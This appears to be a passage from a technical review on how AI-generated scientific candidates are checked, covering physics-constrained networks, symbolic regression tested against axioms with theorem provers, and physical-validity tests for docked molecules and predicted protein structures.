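At each step a diffusion model estimates what the finished sample will be. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this estimate usually settles down for good samples but keeps changing for those in a gap. They therefore calculate its variance over a range of steps,

average of (estimate at step t - mean estimate)²

and discard samples for which it is high.

| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
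|---|---|---|
| Clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Clusters on a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The hands result comes from only about 130 images that the team labelled by eye. Roughly 31 percent of them were bad, and the filter would reduce this share to about 10 percent. The screen is quick because the model makes the estimates anyway, but it could also discard a real discovery that lies in a gap.

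Bhosale and colleagues instead try to prevent the bad samples by penalising overly smooth scores during training. In one type of diffusion model, this reduced the share of invalid playing-card images from 22 to 2 percent, but the share of illegal chess positions only from 71 to 56 percent. They also prove that the model must place at least a certain amount of probability outside the real data. This minimum falls as the score becomes steeper, but the actual amount may not, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

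Sharpening can also go too far. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that smoothing lets these models generate new examples between the training examples. A model with the exact score for a finite training set would only reproduce that set. The aim is therefore to keep blending within clusters and remove it between them, which is difficult when nobody knows where the clusters end.

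### Right in each part, wrong as a whole

The chess images can look right locally but be wrong globally, as when every piece is perfectly drawn but the board has two white kings, which is illegal. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that generative models learn short-range patterns better than long-range ones because short-range patterns recur clearly, while noise more easily hides long-range ones. A generated protein may consist of chemically sound fragments but fold into an unstable shape, and a weather forecast may be accurate in each region but violate a conservation law over the whole planet.

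Small local errors also compound. If each of a structure's 100 joints is right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 100 are right in only 37 percent of structures. A simulation that adds 0.1 percent to a system's energy at every step looks accurate from one step to the next, but after 1,000 steps the energy is 2.7 times what it should be.

If a program can check a model's whole output, developers can use the results to improve its training. Bhosale and colleagues generated 15,000 playing-card images at a time, discarded the invalid ones, added the rest to the training set and trained the model again. By the sixth round, the share of invalid cards had fallen from 8 to about 1 percent. No equally simple set of rules describes proteins or weather, but physicists know some of the laws that govern them and can build those laws into a network.

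### Physics as a penalty

A physics-informed neural network learns the solution of an equation that the researcher already knows. Training minimises a total such as

(average squared error on the data) + λ × (average squared violation of the equation)

where λ sets the weight of the physics. There is usually a similar term for the conditions at the boundary. The program measures the violation at a finite set of points, often chosen at random.

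A small example explains why this doesn't guarantee that the law holds. Suppose a measurement gives the value d, but the law requires c. The number u that minimises (u - d)² + λ(u - c)² is

u = (d + λc) / (1 + λ)

which still violates the law by (d - c)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, a tenth of the disagreement remains. Increasing λ reduces the violation but never eliminates it, and the training also becomes harder if the weights are badly balanced. Even when the data and the law agree, training normally stops before the penalty reaches zero, and the equation may fail between the points where the program checks it.

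*Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Baez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these networks violate a conservation law. It compared an ordinary physics-informed network with one given an extra penalty for violating the law and one whose output was corrected to satisfy it. The conserved quantity was the total of the solution over all of space, which is the total momentum if the solution describes a fluid's velocity.

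| Equation | Error in the total: ordinary network | With extra penalty | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection, one dimension | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0.000007 |
| Advection, two dimensions | 1.17 | 0.004 | 0.000005 |
| Wave | 2.10 | 0.40 | 0.00001 |
| Korteweg-de Vries (shallow-water waves) | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.00001 |

The correction, called a projection, adds the same amount to the solution at every point to make the total correct. It usually made the solution slightly more accurate too, but for advection in two dimensions the solution's error rose from 1.6 percent with the ordinary network to 8 percent with the projection. A solution can therefore have exactly the right total and still be wrong in most places. The method also requires the correct total in advance.

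### Physics as structure

A Hamiltonian neural network has a conservation law built into its structure. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, had a network learn a single function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, and calculated the motion from Hamilton's equations,

q' = ∂H/∂p, p' = -∂H/∂q

It follows that

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) - (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

so H stays constant whatever function the network has learned, apart from rounding and step-size errors in the calculation. On a frictionless spring, an ordinary network's predictions gradually spiralled inwards as if there were friction, while the Hamiltonian network's did not.

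The guarantee covers only the learned H, which may not be the true energy. For example, the false spring law that conserves energy but makes larger swings faster follows from Hamilton's equations if the true energy H is replaced by H + k(H - E)²/2. A Hamiltonian network could therefore fit a single recording with no error and still learn this law. *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) reports that standard networks favour smooth functions here too, so the learned energy may also lack fine detail.

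Conservation may not be the main reason Hamiltonian neural networks predict well. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) attributes most of their advantage to the rule that velocity is the rate of change of position, which researchers can also build into an ordinary network. Together with conservation, this rule singles out the true law of the spring. It also applies to systems with friction, where a standard Hamiltonian network would wrongly impose conservation.

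*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) describes a more flexible design with a separate component for friction. The model learned the remaining physics accurately and stayed stable in long simulations, where unconstrained networks often failed. But the researcher still has to specify which kinds of force and friction are possible, so the model can't discover any others.

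Equivariant networks build in a symmetry instead. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in a chosen set, such as all rotations. If a chemist rotates a molecule, the forces the network predicts rotate with it, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. As Cornelio and colleagues note, this often reduces the amount of data needed, but an expert usually has to specify the symmetry, and combining several can be difficult. The symmetry must also be real. A molecule near a surface, for example, behaves differently when it turns, so a network that sees only the molecule and treats all orientations alike would be wrong.

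Even a correct symmetry leaves many laws possible. Any force that points towards the star and depends only on the masses and the distance is equivariant under rotation. Newton's m₁m₂/r² is one such force, and so is the m₁e^(-r) that PySR found in the experiment with two comparable bodies.

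## Testing candidate equations against the axioms of a theory

A researcher can compare a candidate equation directly with what is already known. Each of the quickest checks covers one property that any acceptable formula must have.

| Check | A formula that fails it |
|---|---|
| Units | F = m₁m₂/r² for the force of gravity: kg²/m² is not a unit of force |
| Sign | q = (112p² - p)/(p² + 10.4p - 9.66) for methane on mica: the amount of gas is negative at pressures between about 0.009 and 0.86 |
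| Limit | q = c√p for gas on a surface: the slope at zero pressure is infinite, but thermodynamics requires a finite one |
| Monotonicity | q = (p² - 10.5p - 15)/(0.00892p² - 1.23) for methane on mica: the amount jumps from plus to minus infinity near p = 11.7, but extra pressure should never remove gas |
| Symmetry | T = √(d³/m₁) for the period of two stars in orbit: the answer changes if an astronomer swaps the labels 1 and 2 |

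Both methane formulas fit the data well. *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2023) lists them among seven that a search program produced from measurements Langmuir published in 1918. The formula with the jump fits best of the seven, within 3 percent of every measurement. The jump is very narrow and lies between the measurements at pressures of 8.0 and 12.8, so the data do not reveal it. The other formula is within about 5 percent of every measurement and gives negative amounts of gas only at pressures below 2.7, the lowest measured.

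A formula that fails a check may still be useful. For example, q = c√p is a special case of Freundlich's formula, which chemists use as an empirical fit to adsorption data. It is wrong near zero pressure but can describe measurements well at higher pressures.

The units check depends on how the researcher treats constants. Suppose a term h m₁^a m₂^b r^c has to be a force, which has units of mass × length / time², and h is a pure number. Matching the powers of mass, length and time gives

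a + b = 1, c = 1, 0 = -2

The last equation is impossible, so no such term exists, and the researcher has to supply another quantity, such as the gravitational constant G. If constants may carry whatever units they need, every formula passes the units check. With scaled data, a strict check can reject a true formula. When distances are in astronomical units, masses in solar masses and periods in years, 4π²/G equals 1 and drops out of Kepler's third law, which becomes T = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)). The check would reject this formula because its right side does not have units of time.

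Software can also introduce errors. Fox and colleagues found that the standard test in SymPy, a computer algebra program, did not accept x³ as a function that never decreases, because its slope is zero at one point, so they had to write their own test.

### Checks before, during and after the search

The easiest approach is to leave the search unchanged and check the formulas it returns against the axioms. This helps because search programs often find the right formula but don't rank it first. When Cornelio and colleagues ran PySR on measurements of binary stars (pairs of stars that orbit each other), its list of eight formulas included √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)), which is Kepler's law in the units they used. PySR could not check which of the eight agreed with Newton's mechanics.

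A researcher can also turn a check into data. To make formulas start from zero, Cornelio's team added an artificial measurement very close to zero gas at zero pressure. This helped. Isobutane on silicalite needs Langmuir's formula for two kinds of site, and the program found formulas of that form only in runs with the extra point. But the same runs also produced

q = (0.226p² + 0.762p - 0.000762) / (0.131p² + p)

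which gives almost no gas at the added pressure of 0.001 and then plunges to minus infinity as the pressure falls to zero. An extra data point constrains a formula only near that point.

Applying the checks during the search is stricter, but Fox and colleagues found that rejecting every formula that broke a rule severely hindered both PySR and the Bayesian Machine Scientist. Both programs work by altering existing formulas, and they often have to go through rule-breaking formulas to get from a good one to a better one. The team therefore penalised these formulas instead of rejecting them. In PySR, they multiplied a formula's error by a fixed factor for each rule it broke. On Langmuir's nitrogen data, PySR found his formula only with these penalties, while the Bayesian Machine Scientist found it with or without them.

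A multiplied penalty shrinks along with the error. A formula that fits perfectly receives no penalty, so this method would not screen out the false spring laws that match a recording exactly. In the Bayesian Machine Scientist, the team instead lowered the prior probability of formulas that broke a rule, which adds a fixed penalty to their score however well they fit. They found that this worked better than the penalty in PySR, and the fixed size of the penalty may be one reason.

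*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) describes SymLang, a program that builds formulas using grammar rules that exclude any with inconsistent units or the wrong symmetry. For example, if a force has to be equal and opposite on the two sides of a resting point, the rules allow x and x³ but not x² alone. On average, the rules removed 71.3 percent of the possible formulas before any fitting. In tests on 133 simulated systems with 10 percent noise, SymLang recovered the exact equation for 83.7 percent of the systems. Without the rules, it recovered 66.2 percent and took 4.2 times as long.

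Strict rules probably help SymLang because a language model writes each formula from scratch instead of improving it step by step, so the rules can't block a route that passes through bad formulas. Recovery rates are likely to be lower on new problems, since Baig and Gillani trained the language model partly on two collections of equations that also supplied test systems. The benefit of the rules is more believable because the versions with and without them used the same language model. SymLang also uses the data to decide whether to impose some of the symmetries, so data from a narrow range could make a false symmetry look real.

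### Proving a formula from axioms

A formula can pass all of these checks without following from the theory. For example, q = a(1 - e^(-bp)) starts at zero, rises steadily and levels off, just as Langmuir's formula does, but it does not follow from his assumptions. AI-Descartes, the program that produced the isobutane and methane formulas, tests whether a formula can be derived from the theory.

The program takes as input the axioms, a description of the permitted formulas, the measurements, and the researcher's preferences, such as the largest acceptable error. The axioms can include quantities that nobody measured. For instance, the data on orbits contain only masses, distances and periods, while the axioms also involve gravitational and centrifugal forces.

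AI-Descartes first searches for formulas that fit the data. It lists the possible arrangements of operations, and for each one an optimisation solver looks for the constants and powers that give the smallest squared error. With addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, there are 60 arrangements up to three levels deep, 4,485 up to four levels and more than ten million up to five. The team stopped at three levels. Even at that depth, a single arrangement can allow about 30 billion combinations of powers, so the solver usually returns a good answer without proving it is the best.

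The program then gives each formula to KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, as a statement to prove from the axioms. Langmuir's case is short enough to do by hand. Let S₀ be the number of sites on the surface and q the number that are occupied. Molecules arrive at a rate k₁p(S₀ - q) and leave at a rate k₂q. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, which gives

q = S₀Kp / (1 + Kp), where K = k₁/k₂

A fitted formula contains numbers where the theory has symbols. The program therefore replaces p/(0.709p + 0.157) with p/(c₁p + c₂), and the prover must show that the formula follows from the axioms for some positive c₁ and c₂. It does when c₁ = 1/S₀ and c₂ = 1/(S₀K). The proof covers only the form of the formula, not the fitted numbers, so the one-site isobutane formula passes despite its poor fit.

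### Measuring the distance from a theory

A yes-or-no test of derivability is too strict for orbits, because the axioms fix the constants as well as the form of the equation. None of the orbital formulas that AI-Descartes found was derivable. The best one contained 0.9967 where the theory requires 1.

The team therefore calculates two errors for each formula f. If yᵢ is the measured value at data point xᵢ, and t(xᵢ) is the value that the axioms imply there, then

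data error = √( Σ ((f(xᵢ) - yᵢ) / yᵢ)² )

reasoning error = √( Σ ((f(xᵢ) - t(xᵢ)) / t(xᵢ))² )

The program finds t without solving the axioms. It gives the prover a statement such as "at this point, f is within 1 percent of the value the axioms require". If the proof succeeds, the program tries a smaller percentage, and if it fails, a larger one. It stops after 20 minutes, or sooner if it has located the error to within 0.0001.

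At the data points, the reasoning error adds little for a formula that fits well, because good measurements already agree with a true theory. A more useful version is the largest relative gap between f and t over a whole region S,

max over S of |f(x) - t(x)| / |t(x)|

where S covers the range of the data in every variable. To test a single variable, the team extends its range by a factor of ten. If the gap grows, the formula depends on that variable in the wrong way.

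For our solar system, the program found T = √(0.1319d³), with the period T in thousands of days. This formula is within about 0.5 percent of the theory over the range of the data, although it contains no masses. It fails for larger masses, which shows up when it is tested over the extended ranges.

The binary stars are a harder test because both masses matter. The team's table of data lists only four pairs.

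| Formula for the period T | Data error | Reasoning error | Largest gap over the range | Variables with the right dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) - m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²) | 0.0023 | 0.0059 | Prover timed out | None |
| (√(d³) + m₁³m₂/√d) / √(m₁ + m₂) | 0.0032 | 0.0038 | Prover timed out | None |
| √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.0058 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | m₁, m₂ and d |

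Of the three formulas, the one with the lowest data error depends on every variable in the wrong way, and the one closest to Kepler's law has the highest data error. Kepler's law itself has an even higher error on these four pairs, about 0.007, so a ranking by fit alone would put the true law last. With such a large search and only four measurements, some wrong formulas can easily fit better than the true one.

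A single calculation shows that the best-fitting formula can differ greatly from Kepler's law. For two stars of 3 and 1.9 solar masses, 40 astronomical units apart, Kepler's law and the formula with 0.9967 both give a period of 114 years, but the best-fitting formula gives 51 years. These masses and this distance are within the range of the data, so the largest gap for the best-fitting formula must be at least 56 percent, even though the prover timed out before finding any value for it. A proof that a gap is small has to cover every point, but one point is enough to prove that it is large, so it makes sense to try a few thousand random points before starting the prover.

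Swapping the labels of the two stars would also show that the best-fitting formula is flawed. But an exact symmetry check would reject the nearly correct formula too, because 0.9967 is not 1, so such checks need some tolerance when applied to fitted formulas.

The reasoning error assumes that the axioms are complete, because otherwise they don't fix the value t. But if they are complete, a physicist could in principle derive the law without any data. In the Kepler test, Newton's axioms already implied the law. The test therefore shows that AI-Descartes can recognise a known law among bad alternatives, which is useful for screening, but it is weaker evidence that the system can help find a new one.

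### When the prover gives no answer

The adsorption test shows how often a prover fails to reach a result. Cornelio's team listed 14 formulas, seven for methane and seven for isobutane. They also used computer algebra to check five conditions: no gas is adsorbed at zero pressure, some is adsorbed at every positive pressure, the amount never decreases as pressure rises, its slope at zero pressure is positive and finite, and its maximum is finite.

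| Prover's result | Number of formulas | Number that meet all five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable | 2 | 2 |
| Not derivable | 3 | 0 |
| Timed out | 9 | 2 |

The two undecided formulas that meet every condition are the ones with the correct two-site form for isobutane. One of them is

q = (1.74p² + 7.61p) / (p² + 9.29p + 0.129)

which is approximately the sum of two Langmuir formulas,

0.82 × 72p/(1 + 72p) + 0.92 × 0.11p/(1 + 0.11p)

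In this formula, sites that hold gas strongly make up a little under half of the surface's capacity, and sites that hold it weakly make up the rest. The team noticed that these two formulas met all five conditions, then proved their shared form by hand.

A time-out means only that the prover found neither a proof nor a counterexample in the time available. More time would settle some cases but not all, because the logic is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every statement in it. The result also depends on how the problem is stated. KeYmaera X proved the two-site formula when the team wrote it with the theory's own constants, but timed out when it also had to prove that suitable values existed for four unknown constants.

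A screen therefore needs a rule for undecided candidates. If a laboratory rejected them all, it would lose both two-site formulas and keep only the one-site formula for isobutane, which fits badly. If it accepted them all, 11 of the 14 formulas would go forward, including seven that break at least one of the five conditions. The best rule here is to apply the conditions first, which leaves four formulas, all derivable. The prover can confirm two of them, so an expert has to look at only the other two.

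The conditions won't always work this well. The formula a(1 - e^(-bp)) would have passed them, but the search could not produce it because it allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Rejecting candidates because the prover ran out of time would also tend to favor simple formulas, whether or not the true law was simple. The prover settled three of the four formulas from searches with at most two constants, but only two of the ten from searches with up to four, and it rejected both of those. Fox's program counts a time-out as a failed check, but it penalizes the formula and can still keep it.

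### Searching with data and axioms together

Checking candidates against the axioms after the search can't recover a formula that the search never found. Given ten slightly noisy measurements for each of 81 physics formulas, the AI-Descartes search recovered 49, so no prover could have picked out the other 32. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) reports this result and describes AI-Hilbert, a program that uses the axioms during the search.

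The researcher first writes each axiom as a polynomial equation, h = 0, or a polynomial inequality, g ≥ 0. The law also has to be a polynomial equation, L = 0. Many formulas with fractions or square roots can be rearranged into this form. Langmuir's formula, for example, becomes q(1 + Kp) - S₀Kp = 0.

AI-Hilbert then looks for a way to write L as a combination of the axioms,

L = a₀ + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + ... + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + ...

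where each b is any polynomial and each a is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. This expression is called a certificate. Wherever the axioms hold, every h is zero and every g is at least zero, so L must be at least zero. If all the axioms are equations, the a terms are unnecessary and L must be exactly zero. Finding the multipliers therefore amounts to finding a proof.

To bring in the data, the program minimises

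Σ |L(xᵢ)| + λ × (size of the part of L that the axioms can't reproduce)

where λ sets how much the theory counts relative to the measurements. The researcher can also insist that the second part is zero, so that the program returns only derivable laws. Two further conditions keep the answer useful. L may contain only measured quantities, and the coefficients of the terms that contain the quantity of interest must add up to 1. Without the second condition, the program could return L = 0 for all values, which is always true and tells nobody anything. The reward for fitting the data then selects among the laws that remain.

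### Kepler's law with its certificate

Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances of two bodies from their common centre of mass, w the rate at which they turn, and τ the orbital period divided by 2π. The forces F_g and F_c are gravitational and centrifugal. To keep the table short, let

N = m₁d₁d₂² + m₂d₁²d₂ + 2m₂d₁d₂²

| Axiom | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| m₁d₁ - m₂d₂ = 0 | Centre of mass | -d₂²w²τ² |
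| (d₁ + d₂)²F_g - Gm₁m₂ = 0 | Gravity | -τ² |
| F_c - m₂d₂w² = 0 | Centrifugal force | (d₁ + d₂)²τ² |
| F_g - F_c = 0 | Balance of forces | (d₁ + d₂)²τ² |
| wτ - 1 = 0 | Definition of the period | N(wτ + 1) |

Multiply the left side of each axiom by its multiplier and add the results. In the three rows that contain forces, F_g and F_c cancel, which leaves

Gm₁m₂τ² - m₂d₂(d₁ + d₂)²w²τ²

Adding the centre-of-mass row turns this into Gm₁m₂τ² - Nw²τ². The last row contributes N(w²τ² - 1), so the total is

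Gm₁m₂τ² - N = 0

The forces and the rate of turning, which nobody measured, have all disappeared. Now let d = d₁ + d₂. Because m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, N equals m₁m₂d³/(m₁ + m₂), and so

τ² = d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))

Since the period T is 2πτ, this is Kepler's third law, T = √(4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂))).

Anyone can check this by hand, without trusting the program that found the multipliers. The check reveals a slip in the 2023 paper, which writes the balance of forces as F_c - F_g = 0. With that sign, the printed multipliers do not add up to the law.

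The team made the task harder by adding a false sixth axiom. This formula, which AI-Descartes had found for planets around other stars, ignores the planet's mass. They limited AI-Hilbert to five axioms and gave it measurements of four binary stars. It left out the false formula and returned Kepler's law. The limit is essential because contradictory axioms imply every statement, so any formula would have a perfect certificate.

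### What limits these methods

The first obstacle is the amount of computation required. The Kepler problem had 18,958 numerical unknowns and six yes-or-no choices, one for each axiom. A harder problem, on the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves, involved 416,392 possible terms. The solver needed only 6.6 seconds, but writing the problem into memory took about four hours on a system with 640 gigabytes. Cory-Wright's team could not solve problems with more than 15 variables and certificates of degree 20 or above. Even 15 variables can form about 3.2 billion different terms of degree up to 20.

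Being limited to polynomials is also a real restriction. The team could handle sines and cosines by calling them x and y and adding the axiom x² + y² = 1, but exponentials, integrals and most differential equations have no simple replacement like this. To derive the speed of a fluid in a pipe, they assumed, correctly, that the speed was a quadratic function of the distance from the centre. If the quadratic had been wrong, they would have tried higher degrees, but no polynomial could have matched an exponential law exactly.

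Most of these tests also involve rediscovering known laws. The researchers chose the axioms and variables knowing the answer, and for an open problem that choice may be the hardest part. SymLang makes the search faster and doesn't use the prover, but Baig and Gillani acknowledge that its user still has to know which symmetries apply, and these may be unclear in a new area of physics.

Few scientific theories exist in a form that a prover can read. In 2023, Cornelio's team judged that tools for extracting axioms from books and articles were inadequate. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio and colleagues report that language models have since become notably better at drawing inferences from simple sets of axioms, although GPT-5 and similar models often proposed only fairly simple formulas for data such as the binary stars. The paper also describes AlphaProof,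 a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers trained it on a million problems that they had translated automatically into Lean, a formal language for proofs.

Cornelio and colleagues doubt that this approach will work broadly in the natural sciences, because scientists have no agreed set of axioms and automatic translation can introduce errors unless a person checks the result. The lack of agreed axioms matters less for screening than for science as a whole, because a check needs only the axioms for one problem, and Langmuir's theory has five. Translation errors are more worrying, because the prover may reject a true formula with a valid proof that uses a mistranslated axiom.

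## Checking generated molecules, proteins and crystals

When a candidate is a structure, the background knowledge is mostly rules about atoms, and a program can check many of them by counting bonds and measuring distances. An atom's valence is the number of bonds it normally forms. Carbon's is four, so a carbon atom with five bonds is almost certainly a mistake. Bonds also have typical lengths, such as about 1.5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) for a single bond between two carbon atoms. Atoms that aren't bonded clash if they come much closer than the sum of their van der Waals radii, which measure each atom's size. For two carbon atoms, this sum is 3.4 Å.

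The charges in an ionic crystal must cancel. In Pb₄Sn₂Sb₂O₁₃, for example, lead has a charge of +2, tin +4, antimony +5 and oxygen -2. The positive charges add up to 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 26, and the negative charges add up to 13 × 2 = 26.

Symmetry is a less clear-cut test, because a crystal can have low symmetry without breaking any physical law. But if a proposed crystal becomes more symmetrical when a chemist treats its different metal atoms as identical, it may be a known compound described differently.

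### Molecules docked in proteins

Drug designers use docking programs to predict how a small molecule (the ligand) sits in a protein. They usually judge a prediction by its root-mean-square deviation from the measured structure,

RMSD = √( (d₁² + d₂² + ... + dₙ²) / n )

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i. A value within 2 Å counts as correct. Because this is an average, a prediction can qualify even if some of its bonds are impossible. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, therefore released a program with 18 further tests. Some of them involve cofactors, which are other molecules or metal ions near the ligand.

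| Tests | A prediction passes if |
|---|---|
| File; chemical sense | Standard chemistry software can read the molecule and assign it consistent bonds and valences |
| Formula; bonds | Both are the same as in the real ligand |
| Handedness; double bonds | Neighbouring atoms have the same arrangement as in the real ligand, not a mirror image or a flipped version |
| Bond lengths; bond angles | Each is between 75 percent of the lowest expected value and 125 percent of the highest |
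| Flat rings; flat double bonds | The atoms lie within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Internal clashes | Unbonded atoms are at least 80 percent of the minimum expected distance apart (the paper's text implies 70) |
| Energy | The energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule |
| Distance to the protein, organic cofactors and inorganic cofactors | Each pair of atoms is more than 75 percent of the sum of their radii apart |
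| Overlap with the protein, organic cofactors and inorganic cofactors | Less than 7.5 percent of the ligand's volume overlaps, after the program shrinks the atoms |

The team set these limits loosely so that nearly all measured structures would pass. Earlier researchers had proposed an energy limit of 7 instead of 100, but that would have rejected about 5 percent of the ligands in a large database of measured structures. An earlier survey also found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality measured structures. Loose limits therefore avoid wrongly rejecting many valid structures, but they let through ligands under considerable strain.

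In 2023, the tests changed the ranking of docking programs. The table compares three neural networks with Gold and AutoDock Vina, two older programs with built-in physical rules. The results are for 85 well-known complexes, many of which were in the neural networks' training data.

| Program | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
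| TankBind | 59% | 6% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% |

TankBind often got the ligand's handedness wrong, and Uni-Mol often got its bond lengths wrong. On 308 newer complexes, AutoDock Vina scored 58 percent, Gold 55 percent and DiffDock, the best of the neural networks, only 12 percent. Using a physics program to shift the ligand's atoms to lower the energy repaired many of the networks' predictions, but DiffDock still scored lower than the two older programs.

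### Newer models and what a pass is worth

Cofolding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein and the ligand together and are far more accurate. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on 196 recent complexes. Pearl scored highest, but some of the team work for the company that makes it, and Pearl also has the most recent training data. The last column is the second divided by the first.

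| Model, one prediction per complex | Passes PoseBusters | Passes and is within 2 Å | Share of passing predictions within 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 66% | 54% | 81% |
| Boltz-2 | 68% | 50% | 74% |
| Chai-1 | 71% | 50% | 70% |
| Boltz-1x | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pearl | 97% | 68% | 70% |

Boltz-1x uses physical rules to steer its output, so nearly all of it passes physical checks. But about a third of the structures that pass are in the wrong place, compared with a fifth of AlphaFold 3's passing structures. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that passing is weaker evidence of correct placement when a model optimises for the test.

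Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* by changing the validity of a model's output without changing the model. They used similar checks on clashes and ligand geometry. In five attempts per target, AlphaFold 3 produced no valid structure for 26 percent of the targets from CASP15, a structure-prediction contest, and Boltz-2 produced none for half of the PoseBusters complexes.

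Rathkopf (2025) attributes AlphaFold 3's reliability partly to penalties for clashes and bad bond lengths during training. According to Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, however, the training included only a limited penalty on bonds, and the model uses clashes mainly to rank finished structures. That would explain why so many faults remain.

The remedy works during the last 40 of the 200 steps in which the model turns noise into a structure. At each of these steps, a short calculation pushes clashing atoms apart and corrects bonds, flat groups and handedness in the ligand. No atom moves more than 0.45 Å per correction. The network undoes about 92 percent of each correction at the next step, but the rest accumulates. This method produced a valid structure for every target in five test sets, with almost no extra computation. Correcting the finished structures once made only 22 percent of a set of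 difficult targets valid.

The correction did not increase the share of ligands within 2 Å. For Boltz-2 on the PoseBusters complexes, that share stayed at 62 percent while validity rose from 50 to 100 percent. Valid structures are still useful because simulations often fail when atoms clash. But when every structure passes the validity check, a laboratory can no longer use it to help choose between right and wrong ones. The correction also does not address anything outside its rules, such as the shape of the protein's backbone.

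Scarpellini and colleagues found that PoseBusters can wrongly report a clash when a ligand binds a metal ion, because it uses the radii of neutral atoms and bonds to metal ions are shorter than those radii allow. Many enzymes bind their ligands this way, so a laboratory that rejected every failed structure would discard some correct ones.

### Disordered proteins and confidence scores

AlphaFold 3 can predict compact folds where a protein has no stable shape. These errors are harder to catch because the folds can satisfy every rule about atoms. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, called such hallucination the biggest issue with their generative approach. AlphaFold 2 usually showed disordered stretches as long, loose loops, which biologists could easily recognise. The developers therefore added predictions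 from an earlier AlphaFold to the new model's training data so that it would produce loops too. This technique, called cross-distillation, strongly reduced the problem, according to *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly*, which used AlphaFold 3 to study a group of proteins.

Users can screen what remains with the model's confidence score, pLDDT, which is a prediction of another score, LDDT. LDDT measures how closely a predicted structure matches a measured one. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains that it is based on the distances between atoms that lie within 15 Å of each other in the measured structure. LDDT is the average of the shares of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If the four shares are 60, 80, 90 and 98 percent, the LDDT is 82. A new protein has no measured structure, so part of the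 network learns to estimate the score instead.

A pLDDT above 70 usually means that the backbone is right, and one below 50 often indicates disorder. A review titled *AlphaFold 3* reports that false folds often score well below 50. This makes the score a useful screen, but several studies have found errors that it misses:

- Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, tested sequences that come from errors in gene prediction and shouldn't fold at all. AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and a third model, ESMFold, gave short ones unexpectedly high scores. The scores distinguished real proteins from spurious ones better above 100 amino acids.
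- *Fold or flop* examined AlphaFold 2's predictions for 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disorder. The model often drew long helices in disordered regions, and standard quality scores could not identify them. Some disordered regions do fold when they bind a partner, so not every such helix is necessarily wrong.
- *The Disordome Paradigm* cites a preprint in which AlphaFold 3 was wrong about order or disorder for roughly a fifth to a third of the residues in disordered proteins.

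A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a fold, but a high one is weaker evidence that the fold exists.

### Altered binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ruined binding sites to test whether cofolding models respect the physics of binding (*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). They started with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids help to hold the negatively charged ATP in place.

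The team ran three tests in which they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. In the first, they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly all the contacts. In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and filled the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They then ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered proteins, and used molecular simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

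| Binding site | Time ATP stays bound in simulation | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | In the pocket, as measured |
| Glycine | 42% | All four: still in the pocket |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two entirely in the pocket, two still biased towards it |
| Very different amino acids | 0% | Still in the original site, with little change |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the protein's backbone can still hold ATP. The other two tests are much stronger evidence. They also produced several structures with severe clashes, which a PoseBusters-style check would probably reject.

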